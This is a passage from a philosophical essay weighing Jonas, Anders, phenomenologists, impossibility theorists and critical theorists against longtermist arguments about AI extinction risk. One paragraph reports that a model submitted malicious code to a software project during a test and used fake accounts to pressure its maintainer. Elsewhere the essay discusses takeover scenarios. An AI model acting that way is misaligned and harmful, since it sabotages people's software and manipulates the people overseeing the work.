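The repair also gives AI companies an excuse. A developer can claim to be building a dangerous system only to prevent something worse, such as a pandemic or a more reckless rival. Jonas's distinction between rescue and improvement suggests asking whether the evil the company wants to avert is as well established as the one it risks, and whether there is a safer way to avert it. A company that could get the same protection from better vaccines would be gambling for progress.

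### Jonas and Anders beside longtermism

Some recent writers treat Jonas as an early longtermist. Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, combines his work with that of Parfit and Bostrom in a single research programme. In this programme, Jonas supplies the reason for caring about the distant future, Parfit the method of comparing outcomes without asking who will exist in them, and Bostrom the practical application.

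The combination is not entirely stable. Jonas's duty, unlike Parfit's case against extinction, involves no total of future value, and adding one would bring back the gamble for a larger future that Jonas forbids. Moreta Reyes also wants an ethics of the future to work with a "fluid" idea of what a human being is, but Jonas's prohibition protects human nature from being treated as fluid. The three agree that extinction is uniquely bad, which is a good basis for joint action on AI but not for a joint theory.

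*Anthropocène et risque existentiel*, a Université de Bordeaux lesson for French students, lists misaligned AI among the hazards and distinguishes four reasons for preventing them: the sum of happiness in thousands of future generations, a debt to earlier generations, humanity's possibly unique place in the universe, and the duty to spare people suffering. Only the first requires adding up future lives. Jonas is closest to the third, though the duty he describes would hold even if the universe were full of other civilisations.

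The lecturer prefers the fourth, partly because the others appeal to scales too vast to move most people. Citing Karin Kuhlemann, the lecturer also links the first three to a focus on technical solutions and spectacular hazards, such as asteroids and AI, with less attention to slow ecological damage. Anders would have recognised the complaint about scale. But a duty to spare suffering gives little reason to oppose a painless extinction, which Jonas and Anders would both have condemned.

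Anders's recent readers have mostly applied his ideas to the climate. Dries and Walker recommend his book as a guide to the present age and also cite Christopher John Müller's *Prometheanism* (2016), which extends his ideas to digital culture. Anders himself had already called machines "pseudo-persons" with silent principles of their own, and he thought they were tending towards a world in which human beings would be superfluous. He meant that machines already direct the people who use them, whether or not the machines think.

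## Phenomenological objections: time, the body and a meaningful life

Jonas and Anders both studied with Martin Heidegger, and Anders wrote his doctorate under Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, including time, the body and other people. Critics who work in this tradition, or share its concerns, object that longtermists describe human life from so far away that they lose sight of why it matters to anyone. A few of them also deny that AI could become dangerous, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

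### Time as people live it

Husserl argued that nobody experiences time as a calendar shows it, with every day equal in length and standing. Someone listening to a melody still has the last few notes in mind and already expects the next, so even a brief present includes some past and some future. Heidegger added that people start from a past they did not choose and live towards a death that nobody else can undergo for them. When longtermists count a life in a million years' time as equal to a life today, they compare the two from no one's standpoint, yet whoever has to act on the comparison lives in a particular present and has ties to particular people. Walter Benjamin gave this objection a political form.

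It does not follow that distant people matter less. The Swiss philosopher Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), finds the usual arguments for that conclusion weak. One is that time itself reduces importance. Even a small yearly discount would defeat the longtermists' calculation. If people valued each year 0.01% less than the year before, the discount over a million years would exceed a factor of 10⁴³. The 10²⁴ people in the longtermists' main estimate, if they all lived then, would together count for less than a billionth of a billionth of one person today. Against this argument, Riedener imagines that the universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years and then carries on, without anybody noticing. Nobody would have less reason to buy their partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow".

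Appealing to personal ties does not help the critic much either. Kinship, gratitude and friendship may justify caring more about some people than about strangers, but people still owe strangers a good deal. If a quadrillion strangers were in danger today, helping them would outweigh almost everything else. So the critic has to explain why far-future people should matter less than strangers alive now.

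Some phenomenologists use lived time to argue for caring about future generations. Adolph (2026), in *Phenomenology and future generations*, reviews a collection whose contributors see each person's existence as interwoven with earlier and later generations. On that view, concern for descendants is already part of how people live, although this is not a concern for total welfare.

### Riedener's argument from alienation

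Riedener works in the analytic style, but his own objection is about what it would be like to live as a strong longtermist.

1. People have more reason to do things that are authentic and that give their lives meaning.
2. Acting for the sake of a value is inauthentic to the extent that one cannot genuinely appreciate it, and the good that a person does gives their life less meaning the more accidental it is.
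3. Nobody today can appreciate what will make far-future lives good, or shape those lives except by accident.
4. So people generally have more reason to help their contemporaries than to help people in the far future.

Riedener illustrates authenticity with Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who finds meditation tedious and took it up to please a former partner. She promotes something whose value she doesn't feel. Riedener thinks someone who works for the far future is in a worse position, because they cannot say what they are promoting. Our descendants might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around listeners who can sense magnetic fields. A donor to Oxfam knows roughly what makes a recipient's life good, even without knowing exactly whom the money will help.

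To illustrate his point about meaning, Riedener imagines Egan, who donates sperm in Buenos Aires, and Djamila, who raises the resulting child with great care. Both contribute to a happy life, and Egan may even have expected the child to be happy. But the daughter's virtues and friendships express Djamila's character and hardly Egan's, so they add more meaning to Djamila's life. Riedener thinks longtermists are like Egan, but much further removed from the lives they affect, and compares them with a Neanderthal who claimed that our enjoyment of classical music gave meaning to his life.

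The argument rests on two premises that Riedener admits are controversial. The first is an objective list theory of welfare, on which a life goes well at least partly because it contains goods such as friendship and achievement, whatever the person feels about them. If only pleasure mattered, people could care about future pleasure without knowing what would cause it. The second premise is that far-future lives will differ radically from ours in ways we cannot foresee. Longtermists would find it hard to reject this premise, since Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom all describe a future beyond anyone's imagination. They could reply that our descendants might still live much as we do. In Riedener's example, an act has a one in a billion chance of affecting 10²⁴ people. If there is a one in ten thousand chance that those people live much as we do, the act still affects 10¹¹ such people in expectation.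 Riedener answers that such a future is very unlikely, and that even if it came about, our influence on it would be almost entirely accidental.

A longtermist can also accept the list but deny that its main items will change. People socialise through video games in ways no cave painter could have predicted, but they still want company, and their descendants presumably will too. Riedener would answer that such general categories are not enough, because someone who dislikes Schoenberg's music but promotes it out of care for "art" is still acting inauthentically.

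This answer works better for creating goods than for preventing disasters. A firefighter who pulls a stranger's child from a burning house has no influence on what the child later comes to love, but few people would say the rescue added little meaning to the firefighter's life. The rescue matters because it is direct and deliberate. AI safety research can be both, at least for people who will be alive when the dangerous system arrives. Riedener counts anyone living within the next couple of hundred years as a contemporary, so if AI killed everyone this century, all its immediate victims would be among the people his view favours. He thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety, and objects only to letting such work crowd out everything else, including help for Ukraine.

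### How much can authenticity weigh?

Far-future people could be so numerous that they outweigh contemporaries even if each counts for much less. If each counted a hundred thousand times less, Greaves and MacAskill's $100 would still be worth as much as saving ten million present lives, 400 million times what it would achieve if spent on bednets. Riedener therefore argues that in some contexts contemporaries take priority however many future people are at stake, rather than offering a discount factor. His reason is that a life in which every choice served the far future would be badly alienated. He does not think this priority always applies, and he finds it hard to say when it does.

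Like the Kantian objections, his objection to longtermism therefore depends on refusing to decide by numbers. Authenticity and meaning give a reason for this refusal, but that reason concerns the helper's life rather than the people who need help. Riedener denies that this makes the refusal selfish. He describes Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools, who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her salary to help animals on Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics, she may do so out of loyalty to her fellow citizens, without thinking about her own fulfilment.

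Kaya is a person, but Riedener's main example is the budget of the United States, and a treasury has no life that could become meaningless. The forum essay *Longtermism, authenticity, and where the burden should fall* concludes that governments, universities and foundations should carry most of the longtermist burden, because they can plan for long periods without becoming alienated. Officials still have to do the work, and taxpayers may not share the goal, but giving institutions most of the burden removes much of the objection to longtermism as public policy.

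A later attempt to strengthen Riedener's case drops both of his controversial premises and attacks temporal neutrality directly. It holds that values matter to people only from some point of view, and that anyone who makes a moral claim has to explain what it has to do with the person who must obey it. Otherwise "You ought to help cyborgs in a million years" would be like "water is H₂O", a fact one might accept without being moved. The critics also say that an agent who adopts the universe's point of view faces too many ways of doing good to tell what to do. This second objection is weak, since strong longtermists give unusually definite advice about where to send $100. The objection about moral authority is more serious, but it applies to every impartial morality, including Kant's, as the critics admit.

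Longtermists can answer that a moral demand may be correct even if it alienates the person who has to meet it. A Virginia planter in 1800 who had grown up among slaveholders, and whose family lived off slave labour, would have found abolition deeply alienating. That made it hard for him to do the right thing, but it was no evidence that abolition was wrong. Riedener could accept the example, because he treats alienation as one reason among others and the claims of enslaved people plainly outweighed it. He needs to show that the claims of far-future people do not outweigh it, and the two sides have little common ground for settling that.

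Longtermists may add that nobody has to think about the far future all day. In 1984 the American philosopher Peter Railton argued that people can judge their way of life by its consequences without making consequences the motive for each act. An engineer who enjoys testing AI systems and likes her colleagues may help future generations more than one who worries constantly about 10²⁴ future lives. Riedener replies that longtermists would still have to regard their friendships and careers as trivial compared with what really matters, and that nobody can honestly see their own life that way.

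### Minds without bodies

Most of those counted in longtermists' largest population estimates are software minds. The Heidelberg psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs holds that such minds cannot exist.

1. Conscious experience arises from a living body's effort to keep itself alive.
2. A computer program has no living body, and nothing is at stake for it.
3. So a program experiences nothing, however well it imitates someone who does.
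4. So estimates that count programs as people are far too high.

Fuchs (2021), in *Menschliche und künstliche Intelligenz* ("Human and Artificial Intelligence"), traces consciousness to the processes that regulate the whole organism, which people feel as hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure. The brain is one organ of that organism and can't work alone. He concludes that a perfect computer simulation of a brain would be no more conscious than a perfect simulation of a hurricane would be wet. In *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience* (2024), an essay for The New Atlantis, he writes more briefly that "only what can die can fear". Georg Gasser (2021), in *Physical Existence and the Vision of Mind-Uploading*, also argues that people who hope to move their minds into computers underestimate how much those minds depend on a living body.

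The comparison with a hurricane does not show that a computer simulation could not be conscious. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, so the comparison works only if consciousness is more like wetness than addition. Fuchs would reject the calculator example, since he says that computers do not calculate and that people calculate with their help. But that already assumes that only conscious beings can calculate. Jonas's argument about metabolism has the same difficulty. Both thinkers make it plausible that human feeling began in the body's needs, but neither shows that feeling could not arise in any other way.

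If Fuchs is right that software cannot be conscious, Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario, in which digital minds fill the Milky Way, is ruled out. That scenario contains 10⁴⁵ lives, while their figures for biological settlers imply about 10³⁶, a billion times fewer. To get below their main estimate, a critic would also have to treat space settlement as almost impossible, and on their figures even that would not make bednets the better choice. A longtermist who is only unsure whether Fuchs is right would reduce the number much less, because a 1% chance that software can be conscious leaves 10⁴³ expected lives if the digital future is otherwise as likely as the biological one.

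The embodiment argument does more damage to Greaves and MacAskill's reply to people who do not regard unlived lives as losses. That reply relied on the welfare of an AI's vast workforce after a takeover, and on Fuchs's view nothing in that workforce could fare well or badly.

Some AI futures also look worse on his view. If people copied their minds into computers and discarded their bodies, they would all die, and the copies would go on reporting that they felt fine. Bostrom worries about something similar in *Superintelligence*, where he imagines a technologically marvellous society with no one there to enjoy it.

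### Does a takeover need a will?

The embodiment argument does not show that capable AI is safe. Fuchs says that a robot would not be intelligent even if it gave the perfect answer in every conceivable situation, because it would not understand its own words. Even if we accept that use of "intelligence", such a robot could be dangerous, because it could answer questions about how to break into a bank or a laboratory.

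Fuchs nevertheless calls warnings of a machine takeover "zweifellos unsinnig" (undoubtedly nonsensical) because they ascribe a will to unconscious systems. His own example of a "smart bomb" counts against this argument. He observes that the bomb seeks nothing and has no relation to its target, since it only corrects its course according to a set value. That may be true, but the bomb still hits its target, so a system can be dangerous without having a will.

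According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July 2026 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Investigators could establish this without deciding whether the model wanted anything.

Fuchs worries that people will hand more and more decisions to systems few of them understand, and that this will give more power to the companies that own the systems. This worry is reasonable and compatible with the fear he dismisses, because a society that has handed over its decisions would find it much harder to stop a system that went wrong. In 2024 he also reassured readers that AI can only perform narrowly defined tasks. That claim is no longer true, and it never followed from his account of the body.

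### The impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, a German entrepreneur who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, do deny the danger. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear". A reviewer for the blog Astral Codex Ten chose it in 2023 after looking for the best book-length argument against an imminent AI catastrophe. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they also deny that machines could have consciousness or a will, but they base their case against the danger on what machines can *do*.

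*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that a machine with general intelligence would have to manage dialogue, that computers can only run mathematical models, and that no such model can capture how people behave in dialogue. It concludes that no such machine is possible. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) extends the argument from dialogue to intelligence as a whole. It argues that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which constantly change and never settle into a fixed pattern, and that mathematicians can model such systems only in part.

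Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain the difficulty through "non-ergodic" processes, in which the average over many cases does not match what happens to a single case over time. In an example they take from the physicist Ole Peters, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average across all gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the starting wealth, while the typical gambler has about half a per cent of it left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning relies on the future resembling its training data and that, because human life is non-ergodic, good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

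That is correct, but the absence of a guarantee does not make failure certain. Humans also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they cope. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they say the human brain has it. They are also strict materialists, so they believe that a physical object already does what they think no machine can. They reply that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions for the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. But engineers don't need to copy a brain particle by particle to match what it achieves, just as they didn't need a model of a bird to build an aeroplane.

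Landgrebe and Smith's argument about benchmarks is stronger. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test in February 2026 and found that 59.4% had material flaws, and models from several developers could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such flaws do not prove their thesis, but they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training.

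Several results from 2026 count against it. In May, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. No solution existed for the model to memorise. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, people could solve all of its environments, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

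Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics and puzzles, unlike life, have fixed rules. But their original example of what machines could never handle was dialogue, which has no fixed rules either. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

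Machines' abilities remain uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on close variants. This gives impossibility theorists some support. It is little evidence of safety, though, because a machine can persuade people or break into computers without being reliable at everything a person can do.

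### The word "existential"

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that they have never seen anyone in the field of existential risk discuss what "existential" means. They write from North America but draw on European philosophers. For Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir, to exist is to live a finite life from the inside and have to make something of it, whereas Bostrom uses "existential" in a technical sense.

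Bostrom defined "existential risk", so calling it "terminal risk" instead would change neither the danger nor his argument. But Schuster and Woods also observe that he treats mortality itself as a problem for technology to solve, which suggests a more substantial objection than one about his choice of words.

1. A human life has meaning partly because it is finite and fragile, so that people have to care for it and choose what to do with it.
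2. The posthuman future that Bostrom hopes for would remove that condition.
3. So reaching this future might destroy something that existential philosophers value, and failing to reach it would not be a catastrophe.

The first premise is plausible for lives of about the current length, but it is unclear how finite a life must be to have meaning. Someone who could expect to live for ten thousand years would still be mortal, could still lose the people they loved and would still have to choose. The conclusion also concerns only the transhumanist part of Bostrom's definition, because a person can accept their own death without accepting human extinction.

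Existential thought also offers a reason to resist extinction. Beauvoir argued in the 1940s that people's projects reach beyond their own lives only if others freely take them up. If nobody comes afterwards, many projects will be cut short. Knutzen has recently made a similar argument, which Masny discusses, that extinction would leave humanity's work, such as science, unfinished. This reason does not depend on how many people would have lived. Knutzen accepts that it would not apply if humanity had never begun doing science or had already completed it.

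Schuster and Woods want people to reduce existential risk by confronting actual suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and poverty, and by improving how they care for one another. They point out that such care, along with technology, helped societies survive COVID-19. Care would also help survivors of an AI disaster, but it could not help if the disaster killed everybody, so people who value care also have reason to want dangerous systems stopped beforehand.

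## Critical theory: longtermism as ideology

Critical theory, the tradition of Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Walter Benjamin, studies how ideas presented as rational can serve domination. Its present-day followers ask whom longtermism helps. They write far more about Elon Musk and Peter Thiel than about Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, so it takes some work to separate the charges that affect the case for AI safety from those that affect only a few billionaires.

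### What an ideology critique claims

In critical theory, an ideology is a set of beliefs that makes existing power look natural or good, whatever its holders intend. For example, a factory owner may sincerely believe that workers are poor because they are lazy. This belief excuses low wages even if the owner never thinks of it that way, and even if some of the workers really are lazy. To call a belief ideological is therefore to make a claim about its effects, which doesn't require showing that the belief is false.

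*Zur Kritik der Endzeiterzählung* ("On the Critique of End-Time Narratives"; Amlinger, Assmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to stories about the end of the world. It argues that critics should check whether such a story fits the facts and also ask which policies become possible once people believe it. *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (Kessler, 2024) takes a narrower definition of ideology from a book Crary co-edited, in which an ideology covers up injustices built into capitalist societies and so helps them continue. A critic who uses that definition has to show that the injustice exists and that the belief hides it.

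Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but she adds that good intentions are no defence. She also criticises the philosopher Kieran Setiya, a fellow critic of longtermism, for treating it as "a mere set of ideas" when it has material effects.

This kind of critique cannot show whether a belief is true. Fire insurers profit from people's fear of house fires, for example, but the risk is real. If a belief suits rich people, or they funded the research behind it, that is a reason to check the research carefully.

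### Calculation and myth

Nosthoff and Maschewski's *Politik der dunklen Aufklärung* ("The Politics of the Dark Enlightenment", 2025) gives the fullest German version of the ideology critique. The article appeared in the Hamburg journal Mittelweg 36, two years after their Republik essay "Apocalypse as a business model".

Nosthoff and Maschewski base their critique of longtermism on *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer and Adorno wrote in American exile during the Second World War. According to the book, people turned to reason to free themselves from their fear of nature. But they increasingly took reason to mean calculation and lost sight of whatever they could not count. Once people stop questioning the calculation, it has the same hold over them as the myths they had escaped.

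1. Effective altruists start from an Enlightenment ideal, which is to help people impartially and on the basis of evidence.
2. Longtermists extend the count to everyone who might ever live, including software minds.
3. With numbers as large as Bostrom's 10⁵⁸, even a far-fetched scenario outweighs any present need.
4. Decisions that look like arithmetic then rest on science fiction.
5. The owners of the technology appear as the people who can save or doom the species.

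This critique describes part of longtermism well, since someone who objects to a conclusion drawn from 10⁵⁸ lives can easily be made to look innumerate. It works less well when the risk is not tiny. The surveyed AI researchers' estimate of 5% would alarm people who had never heard of digital minds.

Nosthoff and Maschewski also borrow mockery from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who no longer wants to pay "techies to fret about AI turning us into paperclips". He is an awkward ally for them, because much of his calm about AI comes from the confidence in science and engineering that they criticise him for.

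They are also wrong to say that Bostrom wants to accelerate technology, and to compare him on this point to Nick Land, the British philosopher who named the Dark Enlightenment. One of their sources is Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), from which Fritz, too, quotes the figure of 10³⁸ potential lives lost for every century that humanity delays settling its part of the universe. Quoted alone, the figure suggests that the paper urges speed, but Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it lowers existential risk by one percentage point. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

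### Did the warnings aim at regulation?

Nosthoff and Maschewski's boldest claim is that in 2023 Musk, Bostrom, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others warned loudly of extinction to influence laws such as the European Union's AI Act, but cared less about regulating AI than about creating a myth around its powers. Their only source is an article by Peter Nagy and Gina Neff that compares the technology industry to stage magicians. The comparison may explain how companies impress the public, but it is not evidence of the motives of three very different men.

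Better evidence exists, and it differs from person to person. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, as the critics' theory predicts. But in 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and the governor vetoed it. People who only wanted AI to look magical are unlikely to have tried to give the state this power over its makers.

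Musk gives the theory some support, more through his politics than through his warnings about AI. In October 2024 he wrote on X that humanity would never reach Mars unless Donald Trump won the presidency and removed "smothering regulations", and added, "This is existential." The next month, he and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy described the federal bureaucracy as an existential threat to the republic. Musk was using the vocabulary of human extinction to argue for deregulation and for dismissing civil servants.

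The claim that warnings magnify AI also depends on facts that an ideology critique is supposed not to need, because a warning magnifies a danger only if the danger is smaller than the warning suggests. In Umbau, Fritz makes a similar charge with the term "criti-hype", coined by the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as complaints. Fritz adds that new technologies often have less impact than people forecast. That suspicion was sensible in May 2023, but it is weak after the AI results of 2026, when systems did much of what sceptics had taken for boasting.

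### Longtermists, neoreactionaries and accelerationists

Nosthoff and Maschewski present Musk, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen as prominent supporters of both longtermism and the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement whose followers call themselves neoreactionaries. One of its leading writers, the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, wants a chief executive with the powers of a king to run the state like a company. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Yarvin has called himself a longtermist and Musk has praised Bostrom and MacAskill.

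Andreessen, however, openly rejects the idea of existential risk. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" appeared on 16 October 2023, five days after the Republik essay. In it he complains of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society and turn it against technology, and he lists "existential risk" among the names the campaign has used, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also writes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

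Thiel fears the people who want to control technology. He expects the Antichrist to come to power by promising safety from technology, probably through a world government. In a 2025 lecture, according to recordings reported by the Washington Post, he named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant. Land went further in "Meltdown" (1994), where he wrote, not as a warning, that nothing human would make it out of the near future.

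Nosthoff and Maschewski can reply that these enemies all expect AI to decide humanity's fate and leave most of the decisions about it to engineers and investors. That is true and worth saying, but someone who wants a law on AI needs to know that Yudkowsky would support it and Andreessen would fund the opposition. Amlinger and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between people who want to hold off the end and people who want to hasten it.

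### The flight to Mars

In *Glaube an Technik, die Besiedlung des Mars und Longtermism als regressive Krisenbearbeitung* (2025), Carla Ostermayer uses Horkheimer and Adorno to explain why rich men's plans appeal to people who will never be rich. She describes faith in technology, the settlement of Mars and longtermism as "regressive" ways of dealing with the climate crisis, meaning that they spare people the fear of the crisis while leaving its causes in place or making them worse.

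Ostermayer's explanation starts with the fear of nature. People overcame it by mastering nature, but that mastery has heated the planet, so the fear is coming back, now mixed with guilt. Someone who feels powerless can escape the fear and guilt by identifying with a billionaire who keeps producing new inventions and rockets. Ostermayer cites a survey in which 45% of young American men had a very positive view of Musk. She also notes that the plans contradict each other, since nobody would need to flee to Mars if technology were going to solve the problem.

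Her best example of ideology is the Seasteading Institute, which Thiel and Patri Friedman founded in 2008 to build self-governing towns at sea. The founders began to connect their project with rising sea levels only after they noticed that doing so improved its image.

Ostermayer's account of longtermism itself is much weaker. She writes that longtermists want to keep alive only the part of humanity that bets on big technology companies or space travel, so that an intelligent elite and its descendants inherit the future. She takes this from critics such as Paris Marx and Rupert Read, and cites no longtermist. Musk's wish for intelligent people to have more children gives the charge some basis, but preventing extinction saves everyone, and Greaves and MacAskill's calculation doesn't depend on whose descendants the 10²⁴ future people are. Mars would also be a poor refuge from a superintelligence,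 which could presumably get there too.

### The eugenic inheritance

Fritz traces the elitism further back. The Umbau essay recounts that the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for humanity's effort to transcend itself, and that he called the search for a eugenic policy "not only an urgent but an inspiring task". Eugenicists, too, believed they were saving civilisation from decline. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a passage on "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children than talented ones. He thought the danger was slight, because measured intelligence had been rising and people would soon be able to enhance it. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in the mid-1990s, but Crary thought the apology was racist as well.

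Transhumanists usually answer that the old eugenicists relied on the state, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements. This difference is important, but it would matter less if parents had to enhance their children to keep up with other families.

The history of eugenics is most relevant to the transhumanist part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. People who decide which changes to human beings would fulfil humanity's potential have to judge which human traits are worth having, and the eugenicists were terrible at that. But this history is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, just as it is no reason to give up correlation that Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were all eugenicists.

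Fritz has a clearer case of ideology in Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, unless research effectively stops. Fritz objects that the conjecture makes human enhancement look inevitable, when somebody has to decide to pursue it. Bostrom's "unless" is a real qualification, but it is easy to drop. The head of an AI company who says that a rival will build superintelligence anyway presents a decision as a fact of nature, and that does make existing power look natural. Against this, Fritz quotes Adorno's remark that "Progress occurs where it ends", which Fritz takes to mean that people become free only when they stop understanding progress as domination.

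### What the living owe the dead

Most of the arguments that draw on Benjamin come from outside continental Europe. Kessler works at the London School of Economics, James Kent at the University of Melbourne and Michael Lazarus at Monash University. All three start from the theses on history that Benjamin wrote in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. In the most famous thesis, an angel looks back at the past and sees a single catastrophe that keeps piling up debris. The angel would like to stay and wake the dead, but a storm drives it backwards into the future. Benjamin writes that "what we call progress is this storm".

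Kessler argues that longtermists have replaced the idea of progress with something harsher. Believers in progress saw the present as one stage on the way to a better future, and they needed the past as evidence that things were improving. Longtermists see the present as a uniquely dangerous moment and believe nearly all value lies in the future. The past no longer matters to them, even as evidence. The living matter mainly for their effect on the future, so people who seem to have little effect on it are treated as debris.

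Kessler overstates this when he says that longtermists reduce the value of people alive today. Longtermists give each person the same value as before, but the living population becomes a smaller share of the total. If the total is 10²⁴ people, the eight billion alive today are less than a hundred-trillionth of it. Someone waiting for a bednet may still end up with the same result as if longtermists had valued them less.

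Kessler takes his remedy from Benjamin, who wanted historians to rescue fragments discarded from official history and confront the present with them. Kessler suggests starting with the Codrington plantation in Barbados. Enslaved people there produced wealth that went partly to All Souls College, Oxford, where Derek Parfit spent his career. Kessler thinks a historian who traces this money will ask why Oxford has the resources to plan humanity's future and other places do not.

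Kent and Lazarus (2024), in *What We Owe the Past*, find a similar gap in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill devotes a long chapter to the abolition of slavery to show that moral change depends on people's efforts and is never inevitable. One of his heroes is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker. MacAskill relies on a biography of Lay by Marcus Rediker but leaves out Rediker's point that Lay opposed the values of the capitalist marketplace as well as slavery. According to Kent and Lazarus, the word "capitalism" appears in MacAskill's book only in the title of a book by the historian Eric Williams, whose economic explanation of abolition MacAskill rejects.

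They connect this omission with Adorno's warning, in a 1963 lecture, that morality degenerates into ideology when it tells individuals what to do without asking whether their society allows them to live rightly. Kent and Lazarus see the result in MacAskill's advice, which in their view comes down to whom to vote for, which charity to support and which billionaire to cheer on. The criticism is fair but limited, because a reader with $100 to spare still has to decide how to use it before society changes, and Adorno gives no help with that.

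An obligation to past generations is also a reason to prevent extinction. Benjamin believed that the dead have a claim on the living, who alone can still do something about the injustice the dead suffered. If everyone died, nobody could meet that claim. Benjamin's readers and longtermists therefore want humanity to survive for different reasons, and they disagree about what people should do now, for example whether Oxford should spend its next million on AI safety or in Barbados.

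### A secular religion?

Critics outside Germany more often compare the fear of AI to religion. In *El apocalipsis* (2026), Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science in Málaga, argues that Silicon Valley has revived millenarianism, the expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfect one begin. He sees an offer of salvation behind the threats, since a superintelligence with the right goals would redeem humanity and one with the wrong goals would destroy it. Industry leaders conclude, he says, that only they know how to bring about the good outcome and that governments must therefore leave them alone.

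Diéguez suspects that the apocalyptic forecasts about AI are a marketing strategy, although he allows that some of the fear is sincere. He asked Google's Gemini, and its answer matched his view on both points, but the output of a language model trained on the public debate is weak evidence of anyone's motives. He distrusts Andreessen's optimism just as much as the forecasts. He wants governments to contain Silicon Valley, which he considers easier and more urgent than containing AI. In practice the two tasks largely overlap, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems.

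The comparison with religion fits some of these people better than others. Amlinger and colleagues distinguish a full apocalypse, in which the world perishes but a chosen few are saved, from a truncated one without salvation. The fear of nuclear war was of the truncated kind. Nobody expected to survive, so the only reasonable policy was prevention. Billionaires who build bunkers or plan floating cities believe in a full apocalypse. Extinction by AI would spare no one, so it resembles nuclear war. Longtermists do hope for a kind of paradise, but they expect to reach it by avoiding the catastrophe, whereas the faithful in the Book of Revelation reach theirs by going through it.

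In *Géopolitique de l'apocalypse* (2025), the French philosopher Jean Vioulac gives a reason to keep analysing an idea after someone has called it religious. He agrees with Karl Löwith that the great philosophies of history were theology in secular form, but he considers this observation insufficient and asks what real experience the religious language expressed. He suggests, for example, that the story of the Fall echoes the time when people gave up foraging and had to work the soil.

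Vioulac treats "apocalypse", which in Greek means an unveiling, in the same way. He argues that Verdun, Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Chernobyl unveiled the destructive power of an industrial society in which people had handed their own power to the state, money and machines, which then ruled them. If he is right, the fear of a superintelligence might express a loss of control that has already begun, even if the details are mythical. He also describes a political response that many people who fear AI want too, which is to contain such powers, as governments have tried to do with nuclear treaties and rules on genetic engineering.

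Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who teaches in Rotterdam, argues in "ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines" (2023) that people who expect machines to replace humanity, whether they hope for it or dread it, have accepted the industry's idea of what machines are for. He thinks they then stop imagining other ways of living with technology. This is a good reason to look for those alternatives, but it doesn't make replacement less likely if companies are working towards it.

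### Who decides and who gains

On 17 April 2026, Crary and the Utrecht philosopher Ingrid Robeyns appeared at "Doing Good in the Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy", a public event of Delft University of Technology. Crary (2026) argued in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that longtermists have done AI companies an enormous favour.

1. AI companies cause harm now, for example by exploiting workers, using huge amounts of energy and spreading false news.
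2. Longtermists hold that the far future matters more than almost any present harm, and that AI will decide how it goes.
3. So building human-level AI looks like the most important philanthropic project there is.
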